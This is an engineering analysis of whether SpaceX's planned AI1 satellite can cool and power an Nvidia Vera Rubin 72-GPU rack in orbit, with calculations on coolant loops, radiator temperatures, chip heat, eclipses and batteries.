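Water absorbs about 4,190 joules per kilogram for each degree it warms. To carry 120 kilowatts with a 10°C rise, the loop has to move 120,000 ÷ 41,900, or about 2.9 kilograms of water per second. The server maker Supermicro sizes its ground cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack (*DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*), which would take about 5.4 kilograms per second at the same temperature rise.

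The pump has to overcome friction in the pipes, the channels of the cold plates and the radiator tubes. Turyshev gives its power as the pressure drop times the volume flow, divided by the pump's efficiency. Nobody has published these values for Kyber Galaxy. With a pressure drop of 2 bar and an efficiency of 50%, both plausible, pumping 2.9 liters per second takes about 1.2 kilowatts, or 1% of the computer's power. A pumped loop therefore uses little electricity, which weakens the argument in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* that passive cooling would save "substantial power".

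Keeping the coolant at a more even temperature takes much more pumping power. Halving the coolant's temperature rise to 5°C requires twice the flow. In the same pipes, that causes roughly four times the pressure drop, so the pump needs about eight times the power, or over 9 kilowatts. Wider pipes would reduce the power needed, but they hold more coolant and add mass. A rise of 20°C would cut the pump's power to about 150 watts, but the coolant would leave at 65°C and the chips nearest the outlet would run hotter.

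### Single-phase loops, two-phase loops and heat pipes

In a single-phase loop the coolant stays liquid throughout, while in a two-phase loop it boils in the cold plates and condenses in the radiator. A kilogram of ammonia at 50°C absorbs about 1,050 kilojoules when it evaporates, compared with about 50 when it warms by 10°C. If half the ammonia boils on each pass, a flow of 0.23 kilograms per second carries 120 kilowatts. The ammonia also stays at nearly the same temperature as it boils and condenses, so the far end of the radiator is almost as hot as the near end.

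A heat pipe works on the same principle without a pump. Liquid evaporates at the hot end, the vapor flows to the cold end and condenses, and a wick or fine grooves draw the liquid back, as a paper towel draws up water. A vapor chamber is a flat heat pipe that spreads heat across a plate. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference* gives its range as up to about a meter. In that paper's design, the chips sit directly on a vapor chamber, and the temperature drops only 5 to 7°C between the chip junction and the radiator.

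| | Single-phase loop | Two-phase loop | Heat pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat carried | 42 kJ per kg of water at a 10°C rise | About 525 kJ per kg of ammonia if half boils | Typically a few hundred watts per pipe over 1 m |
| In weightlessness | Little different, if no gas gets in | Vapor and liquid do not separate by themselves | Works well, but gravity disturbs tests on the ground |
| Mass | More coolant, larger pump | Less coolant, but wide vapor lines and more controls | No pump, but many pipes for a large load |
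| Typical failures | Pump failure, leak | The same, plus uneven flow that lets a cold plate dry out | Leak, trapped gas or overload, usually in one pipe at a time |

Weightlessness causes the most trouble for the two-phase loop. On Earth, bubbles rise and liquid collects at the bottom of a tank, where a pump can draw it off. In orbit, vapor and liquid stay mixed unless surface tension, rotation or the flow itself separates them, and vapor that reaches the pump can stop it from pumping. Boiling can also upset the balance between cold plates that share a supply. A plate with more vapor resists the flow more, so it receives less liquid and makes still more vapor, until its chip overheats. Turyshev expects two-phase loops to need less flow than single-phase loops, but more complex equipment and fault management.

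Heat pipes need no pump, but each one carries less heat as the distance grows. If each carried 300 watts over 1 meter, moving 120 kilowatts that far would take 400 pipes, and moving it 5 meters would take about 2,000. They are better suited to the last stretch, spreading heat from a liquid line across the radiator panel.

Heat pipes also limit the damage when debris or a micrometeoroid hits the radiator. In Turyshev's model, the chance that nothing penetrates the radiator falls exponentially with its exposed area and its time in orbit. If the expected number of penetrations during a mission is one, the chance of none is 37%, and doubling the area lowers it to 14%. One hole can drain a single large loop, whereas a hole in a heat pipe disables only that pipe. Valves that isolate sections of a loop give similar protection but add mass and more parts that can fail.

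The liquid loops planned for Kyber Galaxy are presumably pumped, but Nvidia did not say in its December release which coolant they will use or whether it will boil.

### Water, ammonia and freezing

Water carries heat well, is harmless and suits the cold plates that Nvidia already makes. But it freezes at 0°C and expands by about 9%, which can burst a tube. The table compares it with other coolants at about 50°C.

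| Coolant | Freezes at | Flow for 120 kW at a 10°C rise | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0°C | 2.9 kg/s | Bursts tubes when it freezes |
| 75% water, 25% propylene glycol | about −10°C | 3.1 kg/s | Still freezes easily in a cold radiator |
| Ammonia | −78°C | 2.4 kg/s | Toxic, and needs about 20 bar to stay liquid |
| Hydrofluoroether, an insulating liquid | −135°C for a common type | about 10 kg/s | Carries little heat per kilogram |

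A radiator large enough for a busy computer gets very cold when the computer stops. With no heat from the chips, a radiator that stays edge-on to the Earth and the Sun and absorbs 100 watts per square meter of panel would settle at about −96°C, cold enough to freeze every fluid in the table except the last. A panel with a mass of 5 kilograms per square meter and the heat capacity of aluminum would cool from 45°C to 0°C in about five minutes.

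Operators can keep the tubes warm with heaters, turn the panel toward the Sun, or let the coolant bypass part of the radiator. Each method must work after a fault has shut down the computer, possibly with little power available. Ammonia gives operators much more time than water does, but based on the last figures, it needs protection too.

Ammonia is poorly suited to cooling the chips directly. When moisture is present, it attacks copper, a common material for cold plates. At 50°C it also needs a much higher pressure than data center plumbing normally carries. A designer can instead use two loops, with a water mixture at the chips and ammonia in the radiator, connected by a heat exchanger. The exchanger adds mass and another temperature drop. A 5°C drop would reduce the heat rejected by each radiator face from 456 to about 428 watts per square meter, so the panels would have to be 6 to 7%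 larger.

The choice may also depend on which hardware Nvidia supplies and which the satellite builder supplies. Nvidia does not specify on its product page who supplies the cold plates or what fluid must flow through them.

### What a hotter chip costs

Running the chips hotter would allow a smaller radiator, but it would also increase leakage, the small current that flows through a transistor even when it is switched off. Leakage produces heat without doing any calculation, and this heat warms the chip further.

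Hot chips also age faster. Engineers often estimate this with the Arrhenius equation, which gives the speed of a chemical or physical process as proportional to e^(−E/kT). E is the energy the process needs to start, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption, a chip at 104°C ages 2.8 times as fast as one at 87°C. The real figure depends on which part wears out first. On the ground a technician can replace a failed GPU, but a satellite has to carry spares or lose computing power.

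In April 2026, *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference* estimated how temperature affects Rubin's speed and efficiency. It expressed efficiency as the energy used per token, the word or piece of a word that a language model processes at a time.

| Coolant or radiator | Junction | Core voltage | Clock speed | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25°C | 30–32°C | 0.64 V | 2.78 GHz | 0.170 J |
| 35°C | 40–42°C | 0.74 V | 2.60 GHz | 0.204 J |
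| 45°C | 85–90°C | 0.82 V | 2.38 GHz | 0.213 J |
| 60°C | 103–105°C | 0.85 V | 2.05 GHz | 0.274 J |
| 85°C | 105°C, slowed down | 0.88 V | 1.35 GHz | 0.322 J |

Only the 45°C row starts from published operating conditions, and even its junction temperature is an estimate. The paper extrapolates the other rows and notes that they need experimental confirmation. The rows also describe different chips, so warming or cooling one Rubin GPU would not reproduce them all. For each temperature, the calculation uses transistors with a suitable threshold voltage, the voltage at which they switch on. A low threshold allows a lower supply voltage, which saves energy, but it increases leakage. The two coldest rows also assume a vapor chamber instead of the usual cold plate, which is why the junction temperature rises by more than 40 degrees when the coolant temperature goes from 35 to 45°C.

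If these figures are right, Rubin is better off without a hotter radiator. Raising the coolant from 45 to 60°C lowers the clock speed by 14% and raises the energy per token by 29%. The paper assumes the radiator is as hot as the coolant, so each face gives off 629 watts per square meter instead of 523, a gain of 20%. Because the heat per token grows more than the radiator's output, the satellite needs about 7% more radiator and 29% more solar power for the same number of tokens. At 85°C the radiator would be about 6% smaller per token, but the satellite would need 76% more GPUs to make up for the lower clock speed.

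This result depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of how leakage rises with temperature. Between 45 and 60°C, the estimated leakage energy per token more than triples, even though the calculation switches to transistors that leak less at a given temperature. If it rose by only half as much, the 60°C radiator would be about 2% smaller per token instead of 7% larger. The paper also proposes a satellite with cool chips, so its authors have a reason to look for large penalties at high temperatures. Still, the gain from a hotter radiator is much smaller than the fourth-power law alone would predict, because the radiator must also remove the extra heat that hotter chips produce.

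### Could a heat pump make the radiator hotter?

A heat pump can keep the chips cool while the radiator runs hot. It works like a refrigerator. A fluid evaporates at low pressure and absorbs heat from the chips' coolant. A compressor then squeezes the vapor until it is hotter than the radiator, where it condenses and gives up its heat.

The compressor needs power, and the laws of thermodynamics set a minimum:

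minimum power = heat removed × (hot temperature − cold temperature) ÷ cold temperature

Raising heat from 50°C to 90°C (323 to 363 K) takes energy equal to at least 12% of the heat removed. A real machine might need twice that, about 25%. For a 120-kilowatt computer, the compressor would then use 30 kilowatts, and the radiator would have to get rid of 150 kilowatts instead of 120.

The hotter radiator can be smaller, even though it has more heat to shed. With the same drops inside the radiator as before and 100 watts absorbed per square meter of panel, each kilowatt of computing needs about 0.92 square meters of panel instead of 1.23. But the compressor's 250 watts require another 0.63 square meters of solar cells, twice the radiator area saved, at the 400 watts per square meter that *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* assumes. The heat pump also adds mass, and its compressor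 would have to run for years without maintenance. A heat pump could still make sense if radiators turned out to be much heavier or harder to unfold than solar arrays of the same size.

SpaceX does not seem to plan to use chillers, which it lists among the equipment that its satellites avoid. It expects to reduce the power spent on cooling "by an order of magnitude" compared with data centers on the ground. A pump that uses about 1% of the computer's power would fit that claim if the ground system used 10%. SpaceX does not specify which kind of data center it means, and a Vera Rubin rack on the ground already runs without chillers for most or all of the year, so the saving over that rack would probably be smaller.

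## Can SpaceX's planned satellite cool a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs?

SpaceX has published the power the AI1 satellite will supply to its computer and the size of its radiator, which are enough to estimate the radiator's temperature. AI1 could probably cool 72 Rubin GPUs if the whole computer drew about 120 kilowatts, roughly half of what it can draw on the ground. The coolant would have to be about 20 degrees warmer than in Nvidia's ground rack, and there would be little margin for error.

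### Kyber Galaxy

Nvidia spreads the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs over 18 modules called compute blades, each with four GPUs and two CPUs. Nine more blades hold the switches that pass data between the GPUs. In the ground rack, cables connect the compute blades to the switches. Kyber Galaxy instead uses a circuit board called a midplane, as GeekRadar explains. The board saves space and presumably leaves fewer connections that could shake loose during launch.

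The layout resembles Kyber, a larger rack that Nvidia is developing for use on the ground. Nvidia stands Kyber's compute blades upright "like books on a shelf" and connects them to switches at the back through a circuit board called a midplane. According to Tom's Hardware, Kyber has been delayed by more than a year, to 2028. Its midplane has to connect 144 GPU packages, and copper traces carry signals less cleanly as a board gains layers. Kyber Galaxy has half as many GPUs, so its board should be easier to make, but it is unclear how much of the design the two racks share.

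If Nvidia meets its target of shrinking the computer to a third of the ground rack's volume, each liter will produce up to three times as much heat at the same power. The cold plates and pipes will be harder to fit in, but the radiator's size won't change.

*Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit* (Faisal, 2026) also mentions low-outgassing materials. Many plastics and glues release vapor in a vacuum, and the vapor can condense on colder surfaces nearby. If it forms a film on a radiator, the film can darken in sunlight and make the radiator's coating absorb more heat. Using low-outgassing materials inside the computer therefore helps protect the cooling system.

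### AI1

SpaceX presented its planned AI1 satellite in a video in June 2026, a few days before its initial public offering. The satellite would be 70 meters across and 20 meters tall when unfolded, and would orbit at about 600 kilometers. Its computer would get 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. For cooling, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing* (2026) lists up to 110 square meters of deployable liquid radiators, redundant pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids.

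These figures may still change. The presentation labeled its technical details "draft", according to a press report reposted by the blogger paserbyp, and an earlier rendering had suggested a satellite about 170 meters across. But the radiator area stayed at 110 square meters for at least a month. Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space* (2026) reported the same figure in July, when SpaceX opened a website for the constellation.

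The benefit of the redundant loops depends on their layout. If both loops run through every panel, either one can take over when the other's pump fails. If each loop serves half of the panels, losing one leaves 55 square meters of panels, enough to radiate about 60 kilowatts at the same temperature, so the computer could continue at half its average power.

SpaceX has not named the coolant. TechSpot considers water unlikely and ammonia more plausible. Ammonia needs about 20 bar to stay liquid at 50°C but nearly 40 bar at 77°C, a temperature AI1's coolant could well reach. AI1's tubes would therefore need thicker walls than those of a cooler radiator, which would also give them some protection against small debris.

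### How hot the radiator has to be

SpaceX does not appear to have published the radiator's operating temperature, so the temperatures below are calculations. At the peak load of 150 kilowatts, each square meter of panel has to shed 150,000 ÷ 110, or 1,364 watts. At the average load it is 1,091 watts. For a panel that radiates from both faces with an emissivity of 0.9 and absorbs nothing, the Stefan-Boltzmann law gives:

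T⁴ = 1,364 ÷ (2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)

The result is 340 K, or 67°C. The third column of the table assumes that the panel also absorbs 100 watts per square meter, as in the earlier examples. The last column shows the result if SpaceX's figure of 110 square meters includes both faces, so that the panels cover only 55 square meters.

| Compute load | 110 m² of panel, nothing absorbed | 110 m² of panel, 100 W/m² absorbed | 55 m² of panel, nothing absorbed |
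|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kW (average) | 48°C | 56°C | 109°C |
| 150 kW (peak) | 67°C | 73°C | 131°C |

SpaceX does not seem to have specified whether the 110 square meters is the area of the panel or the combined area of its two faces, but it is almost certainly the area of the panel. If it were the combined area, as in the last column, the radiator would be hotter than the Rubin GPU's limit of 105°C even at the average load, so the satellite would need a heat pump, which SpaceX does not seem to plan. Both faces must also radiate, because a 110-square-meter panel with only one working face would reach the same 109 and 131°C.

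At the average load, the effective temperature of the whole radiator panel is 56°C, well below the chips' limit. But the coolant that heats the panel has to be warmer than that.

### The ground rack draws more power than AI1 can supply

At 1,800 watts each, 72 Rubin GPUs draw about 130 kilowatts. That is more than AI1's average compute payload, and it leaves only 20 of the peak 150 kilowatts for the 36 CPUs, the network switches and power supply losses.

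The complete rack draws much more, roughly 190 kilowatts on the ground when tuned for efficiency and 230 when tuned for speed. Supermicro's cooling figure of 227 kilowatts per rack is near the top of this range. AI1 supplies 53% of those 227 kilowatts on average and 66% at peak.

SpaceX probably did not choose these numbers with Vera Rubin in mind. In June, Musk compared AI1's payload to a rack of Nvidia's previous-generation GB300s, which draws around 140 kilowatts. Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin satellite only in August. SpaceX also describes AI1 as "AI chip vendor agnostic" and able to carry compute modules from any supplier, so the radiator has to suit other chips.

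In its August summary, Nvidia wrote that the first satellite would use an "optimized" NVL72. A lower power limit could be one of the changes. Operators already cap GPU power on the ground, so this would not require redesigning the chips.

AI1's 120 kilowatts could run about 38 of the 72 GPUs at full power, along with their share of the other equipment. Running all 72 more slowly would make better use of the same electricity, because a chip with a lower clock speed can also use a lower voltage, so its power use falls faster than its speed.

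### From the radiator back to the chips

In the earlier temperature budget, the coolant was assumed to be 3°C warmer than the radiator's tube walls, and the panel to radiate 85% of its ideal heat. Under the same assumptions, and with 100 watts absorbed per square meter, the coolant in AI1 would average 72°C at a load of 120 kilowatts. If it warmed by 10°C in the computer, it would enter at 67°C and leave at 77°C. Vera Rubin's highest inlet temperature on the ground is 45°C.

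The 22-degree difference matters less because the GPUs would also draw less power. At 1,800 watts each, the GPUs account for about 57% of a 227-kilowatt rack's power. If they had the same share of 120 kilowatts, each would draw about 950 watts, and the temperature drop between junction and coolant would shrink from 37°C to about 20°C.

| | Ground conditions | AI1, 120 kW | AI1, 150 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
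| Power per GPU | 1,800 W | about 950 W | about 1,190 W |
| Coolant inlet | 45°C | 67°C | 85°C |
| Coolant average | 50°C | 72°C | 90°C |
| Junction, typical chip | 87°C | 92°C | 115°C |

At the average load, a typical GPU in orbit would be only about 5 degrees hotter than on the ground. The chips nearest the coolant outlet would reach about 97°C, which matches the 370 K that Musk gave for GPUs in January. At the peak load, even a typical chip would exceed the 105°C limit if the load lasted long enough for temperatures to settle. On these assumptions, the hottest chips would reach the limit at about 130 kilowatts, so AI1 could run continuously at its average load but not at its peak.

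The hottest chips are 8 degrees below their limit, which is a small margin given how many of the inputs are guesses. The next table shows how much some plausible changes would move the coolant temperature at 120 kilowatts.

| Change | Effect on the coolant |
|---|---|
| Emissivity of 0.8 instead of 0.9 | 10°C warmer |
| 15% of the radiator's view blocked | 14°C warmer |
| 200 W/m² of panel area absorbed instead of 100 | 7°C warmer |
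| Heat exchanger between a water loop and an ammonia loop | 5°C warmer |
| Panel radiates 95% of its ideal heat instead of 85% | 9°C cooler |

A partly blocked view of space would by itself push the hottest chips over the temperature limit and reduce the continuous load to about 113 kilowatts. A two-phase loop, which keeps the panel at a more even temperature, could recover most of the lost capacity. If the GPUs used two thirds of the 120 kilowatts, their junctions would be about 3 degrees hotter.

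SpaceX's average of 120 kilowatts falls within the roughly 113 to 130 kilowatts that these estimates give for continuous operation. This suggests that the company sized its radiator for real chips and allowed for losses between chip and panel. It does not show that the radiator will perform as planned, and designers normally want more than a few degrees of margin at the end of a satellite's life.

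### Warmer coolant or a larger radiator

Keeping Vera Rubin's coolant at its ground temperature would require more radiator than AI1 has. With an inlet temperature of 45°C, each square meter of panel sheds about 812 watts after subtracting the absorbed heat. The 110 square meters then handle 89 kilowatts, and higher loads need more:

| Computer's power | Panel area at 45°C inlet | Compared with AI1 |
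|---|---|---|
| 89 kW | 110 m² | the same |
| 120 kW | 148 m² | 34% more |
| 150 kW | 185 m² | 68% more |
| 227 kW | 280 m² | 2.5 times as much |

The last row describes a full-power ground rack, which AI1 could not run even with the larger radiator because the satellite does not have enough electricity. For the loads AI1 can power, the extra radiator area is 38 to 75 square meters. SpaceX would have to fold the extra panels into the rocket, protect them from debris, and add coolant and tubing for them.

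Running the coolant warmer requires no extra panels, and Nvidia and SpaceX may have allowed for it in their joint redesign. The 45°C limit applies to a rack whose GPUs run at full power, so they could have agreed on a higher inlet temperature for orbit, though they have not published one.

The same liquid also cools the memory, network chips and power converters, so they would have to tolerate warmer coolant too. Some of these parts have lower temperature limits than the GPU, and their heat may not fall as much when the GPUs slow down. The designers could send liquid from the radiator to the parts with the lowest limits first and let it warm up before it reached the GPUs. But AI1's coolant would be at 67°C even when it left the radiator, so this would help only parts whose limits are slightly too low. A part that needed 45°C coolant would require its own, cooler section of radiator.

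A GPU at 92°C ages about 1.4 times as fast as one at 87°C, according to the Arrhenius estimate used earlier. Lower voltage slows some forms of aging, so the real difference could be smaller.

### How long a peak could last

The 150-kilowatt figure is probably meant for short bursts. Quartz reports that AI1's solar panels are rated at 150 kilowatts in total. A computer that used all of that power would leave none for the pumps, lasers and steering, unless batteries supplied the extra power.

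When the load rises, the radiator, the coolant and the computer can also absorb some of the extra heat for a short time before the panel radiates it. How long this lasts depends on their mass. A radiator with 5 kilograms of aluminum per square meter, a half-ton computer and about 100 kilograms of coolant would together absorb roughly 1.2 megajoules for each degree they warmed.

If the load jumped from 120 to 150 kilowatts, the chips' extra power would raise their junction temperature by about 5°C within seconds, leaving 3 of the 8 degrees of margin. The equipment would warm more slowly, at first by about 1.5°C a minute, and the hottest GPUs would reach their limit after two to three minutes.

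A satellite that had been running at 60 kilowatts could hold its peak much longer, because its radiator would start out near 9°C. With the same masses, a burst of 150 kilowatts could last about 20 minutes. Demand is often uneven when an AI model serves many users, so software could schedule heavy work for when the radiator is cool. Training a model keeps the GPUs busy for days or weeks, so the average load would matter much more.

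### Can the satellite sustain 3.6 exaflops?

Based on the comparison of power supplies, AI1 probably could not sustain Nvidia's peak figure of 3.6 exaflops with every GPU fully busy.

The relation between power and clock speed gives a rough range for the sustained speed. If voltage could fall in proportion to speed, power would vary with the cube of speed, and 53% of the power would allow 81% of the speed. If voltage could not fall at all, speed would also drop to 53%. AI1 would therefore sustain between 1.9 and 2.9 exaflops at its average load. The true figure is probably between these limits, since transistors need a minimum voltage to switch reliably. At 150 kilowatts, the same calculation gives 2.4 to 3.1 exaflops.

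Users might not notice the full difference. When a language model writes an answer one token at a time, the GPU often waits for data from its memory, leaving its arithmetic units partly idle. It then draws less than its maximum power, and a lower clock speed slows it only a little. The slowdown is greater when the model reads a long prompt, because the GPU can process many tokens at once and uses more of its arithmetic units.

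To settle the question, Nvidia would have to publish how many tokens per second the computer can sustain on a named model, and at what power draw and inlet temperature.

### What supporters and critics say about the cooling

SpaceX's public case for the design relies mostly on its experience. According to Tom's Hardware, Musk told SpaceNews in March that it was "safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space" and pointed to more than 10,000 Starlink satellites. In the June video, according to the Miami Herald, he described an AI satellite as "essentially a lot of solar cells, a radiator" and some laser links, and called it easier to design than a Starlink satellite. Ian Dahl, an engineer quoted by TechSpot, similarly said that AI1 does not need Starlink's large phased-array antennas.

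Musk's and Dahl's arguments have little bearing on the radiator. Leaving out antennas, which are difficult to design, does not help to cool 120 kilowatts of computing. With Starlink, SpaceX has shown that it can build satellites in large numbers and keep their electronics at working temperatures. But a Starlink V2 mini's solar arrays supply perhaps 24 to 40 kilowatts, by the estimates discussed earlier, so AI1 would have to reject at least three times as much heat. SpaceX says AI1 borrows heavily from the newer Starlink V3, including its thermal-management systems, but has not published their capacity.

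The critics offer few calculations either. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called the whole idea of orbital data centers "ridiculous" earlier in 2026. *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs are designed for Elon Musk's orbiting AI data* (Dent, 2026) also mentions doubts among experts. The most specific objection in this coverage comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which compares AI1 with the International Space Station. The station's main cooling system rejects about 70 kilowatts from 422 square meters of radiator. AI1 would have to shed more than six times as much heat per square meter, which would require a much hotter panel or a better view of space.

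To check the design, an engineer would first need the radiator's temperature, then its coating and orientation, and the power and inlet temperature of Kyber Galaxy. With those figures, the calculation would take a few minutes. Until Nvidia and SpaceX publish them, outside estimates will differ by 10 degrees or more, about as much as the margin.

### When the hardware is due to fly

SpaceX planned the first AI1 prototypes for early 2027 and mass production for later that year, according to Notebookcheck's July article. On its own site, SpaceX gives "as soon as late 2027" for producing and deploying thousands of satellites from its new factory in Bastrop, Texas.

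The Nvidia computer is due later, in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Musk's August announcement. The target was still 2027 in early December, according to *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026). It is unclear whether the early prototypes will carry any Vera Rubin hardware, or whether SpaceX still expects to fly them before the fourth quarter.

The license is no longer an obstacle to a first flight. In November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites, authorized up to one million Starmind satellites at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometers (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). According to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026), SpaceX still has to satisfy the FCC about debris before it can use four of its six proposed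 bands, those above 600 kilometers. AI1 is planned to fly at about 600 kilometers, at this boundary. The license's first deployment deadline is November 25, 2033, so a delay of a year or two would not endanger the license.

According to Tom's Hardware, the companies have to adapt the ground rack before the flight so that it can reject heat through radiators, withstand particle radiation and launch vibration, and run without servicing. A prototype could test the cooling before these changes are finished. Electric heaters can produce the same 120 kilowatts as the computer, and sensors on the panels would show within a few orbits how hot the radiator has to run.

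## Do the solar arrays or the radiators limit the satellite?

AI1 needs more than five times as much solar array area as radiator panel area, and on most plausible assumptions the array is also heavier. The power supply therefore contributes more to the satellite's size and launch mass than the cooling does. But nearly all the power from the array becomes heat that the radiator must remove, so a shortage of either power or cooling forces the computer to slow down.

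### From sunlight to the chips

Sunlight near the Earth carries about 1,361 watts per square meter, and a solar cell turns only part of it into electricity. A photon, the smallest unit of light, can free an electron in the cell only if it has enough energy, and any surplus becomes heat. An array also loses power through reflection, gaps between cells and any tilt away from the Sun. Turyshev assumes a new array produces 300 watts per square meter, or 22% of the sunlight.

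The chips need this electricity at a much lower voltage than the array supplies. A Rubin GPU's core runs at roughly 0.8 volts, so at 1,800 watts it draws more than 2,000 amperes. A cable carrying that much current over several meters would be very heavy or waste much of the power. Designers therefore send the power across the satellite at a higher voltage and a smaller current. They then lower the voltage in stages, the last right beside the chip, and lose some energy at each stage.

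Solar cells also age, mainly because particle radiation knocks atoms out of place in their crystals. An array has to be large enough at launch to supply the computer at the end of the mission. With Turyshev's base values, one square meter of array delivers the following:

| Stage | Watts per square meter of array |
|---|---|
| Sunlight | 1,361 |
| Output of a new array | 300 |
| After conversion and distribution (92% remains) | 276 |
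| After the cells have aged (85% remains) | 235 |
| After an allowance for time without full sunlight | 222 |
| After pumps, steering, communications and the last conversion losses | 177 |

Only 13% of the sunlight reaches the computer as electricity.

Some of these losses add to the radiator's heat load. The array radiates the heat from its own cells, but heat from the power electronics usually has to go through the radiator. Turyshev therefore sizes the radiator for 1.25 megawatts of heat when the computer uses 1 megawatt. If AI1's power electronics put an extra 10 kilowatts into the coolant loop, the radiator would run about 6 degrees hotter, using up most of the 8-degree margin estimated earlier.

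### Eclipses in a dawn-dusk orbit

At their altitude of about 600 kilometers, SpaceX's AI1 satellites are in continuous sunlight for only about nine months of the year, although SpaceX says they "capture continuous solar power". Philip Johnston, chief executive of the orbital data center startup Starcloud, likewise said in Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings* that satellites need no batteries because "they're 24/7 in the sun".

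A satellite at 600 kilometers stays out of the Earth's shadow if the Sun is at least 66 degrees from the plane of its orbit. A dawn-dusk orbit meets this condition most of the time, but its plane is tilted about 8 degrees from the poles, and the Earth's axis is tilted by 23 degrees. These angles partly cancel at one solstice, when the Sun is 74 degrees from the plane, and add up at the other, when it is only 59 degrees away and the satellite passes through the shadow.

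Turyshev gives a standard formula for the length of an eclipse:

cos φ = √(1 − (R/r)²) ÷ cos β

The fraction of the orbit in shadow follows from cos φ = √(1 − (R/r)²) / cos β, where φ is half the angle of the orbit that lies in shadow, R is the Earth's radius, r is the satellite's distance from the Earth's center, and β is the angle between the Sun and the orbital plane. For a 600-kilometer orbit, R/r is 0.914 and the square root is 0.406. At the worst solstice, cos β is about 0.518, which gives φ = 38.5°. The satellite is therefore in shadow for 77° of each orbit, or about 21 of every 97 minutes.

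The same formula gives eclipses for about three months around that solstice, lasting 16 to 17 minutes on average. But Turyshev's table of orbits gives an eclipse time of about zero for a 600-kilometer dawn-dusk orbit. A higher orbit shortens the eclipses, but even at 1,002 kilometers, the top of SpaceX's licensed range, they would last up to 13 minutes.

To run AI1's computer at 120 kilowatts through an average eclipse takes about 33 kilowatt-hours, but the battery has to be large enough for the longest:

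120 kW × 21/60 h = 42 kWh

The battery has to hold more than 42 kilowatt-hours, because deep discharges wear it out and it loses capacity with age. In the base case, Turyshev assumes that the satellite uses 80% of the battery's charge and that the battery still has 80% of its original capacity at the end of the mission. The battery then needs a capacity of 42 ÷ 0.64, or about 66 kilowatt-hours, when new. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, within Turyshev's range of 150 to 265, its mass would be about 330 kilograms.

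The battery would go through about 1,400 eclipses a year, or 7,000 in five years. Limiting each discharge to 40% to make it last would double its mass to 660 kilograms. The dawn-dusk orbit still saves a lot compared with an ordinary orbit at 550 kilometers, where eclipses last up to 36 minutes and occur on nearly every circuit. With the longest eclipses, the array would need to be about two thirds larger than in constant sunlight, because it has to power the computer while recharging the battery.

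SpaceX could do without most of the battery by pausing the computer in the dark. The satellite spends only about 4% of the year in shadow, so it would lose little computing time. But the radiator would keep losing heat. With the pumps running and the equipment masses assumed earlier, the radiator would cool from 56°C to 0°C in about 14 minutes and reach about −14°C by the end of the longest eclipse. Running the computer at 20 kilowatts instead would keep the radiator near −3°C and require only about 55 kilograms of battery. A water and antifreeze mixture could withstand that cold, though frequent heating and cooling strains the joints between chips and circuit boards.

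### AI1's average and peak power

Quartz reports that AI1's solar panels produce 250 watts per square meter and 150 kilowatts in total. That requires 600 square meters of array (150,000 ÷ 250), about 5.5 times the 110 square meters of radiator panel. Spread along the full 70-meter wingspan, the array would be about 8.6 meters wide.

An output of 250 watts per square meter is 18% of the incoming sunlight, which is typical of mass-produced silicon cells. The multilayer cells on many science satellites convert around 30% and would reduce the array to about 370 square meters, but they are far more expensive. SpaceX appears to have accepted a larger array in return for cheaper cells. TechSpot reports that the arrays draw on the design of the Starlink V3 satellite.

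SpaceX does not seem to have explained why the computer gets 150 kilowatts at peak but only 120 on average. Several explanations would give a figure close to 120:

| Possible reason for the lower average | Result |
|---|---|
| Recharging the battery during the longest eclipses, with a 10% loss in the battery | 115 kW |
| Conversion losses and aging cells, with Turyshev's values | 117 kW |
| Pumps, steering and other equipment, with Turyshev's 25% overhead | 120 kW |
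| Heat the radiator can shed continuously, as estimated earlier | 113 to 130 kW |

The average could also reflect uneven demand from users rather than a hardware limit. The reasons in the table could not all apply in full, because their effects multiply. Conversion losses, aging and Turyshev's overhead would together leave the computer only 94 of the array's 150 kilowatts, even in constant sunlight. SpaceX must therefore expect smaller losses, or its 150-kilowatt figure must already allow for some of them.

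Based on the published figures, a larger radiator alone would not let AI1 run at 150 kilowatts all the time, because the array has no power to spare beyond that. If SpaceX enlarged only the array, the chips would overheat. To add 1 kilowatt of computing, SpaceX would need at least 4 more square meters of array and about 0.9 more square meters of radiator at the radiator's present temperature.

### Turyshev's model

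Turyshev's 2026 model gives the mass of each part for a computer that uses 1 megawatt. The base case is a satellite in a high-sunlight orbit, with all parts large enough to work at the end of the mission.

| | Area | Mass | Mass per kilowatt of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar arrays | 5,640 m² | 16.9 metric tons | 16.9 kg |
| Batteries | – | 0 | 0 |
| Radiators | 2,500 m² | 12.5 metric tons | 12.5 kg |
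| Subtotal | | 29.4 metric tons | 29.4 kg |
| Rest of the spacecraft | | 5 to 30 metric tons | 5 to 30 kg |
| Total | | 34 to 59 metric tons | 34 to 59 kg |

The last column is the specific mass, in kilograms of satellite per kilowatt of computing. The solar arrays account for 57% of the subtotal and the radiators for 43%.

The array mass depends on an assumed output of 100 watts per kilogram, including the structure that unfolds and supports the cells. The radiators run at 350 K (77°C), absorb 150 watts per square meter and have a mass of 5 kilograms per square meter, including pipes, supports and puncture protection. Turyshev also calculates an idealized subtotal of 22.8 kilograms per kilowatt, which leaves out conversion losses, aging and absorbed heat. Including them adds 29%.

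Turyshev assumes no eclipses and therefore includes no battery mass. A battery for 21 minutes of darkness would add about 3.4 kilograms per kilowatt, based on the values used above for AI1. That is much less than the mass of the arrays or the radiators, so leaving it out makes little difference.

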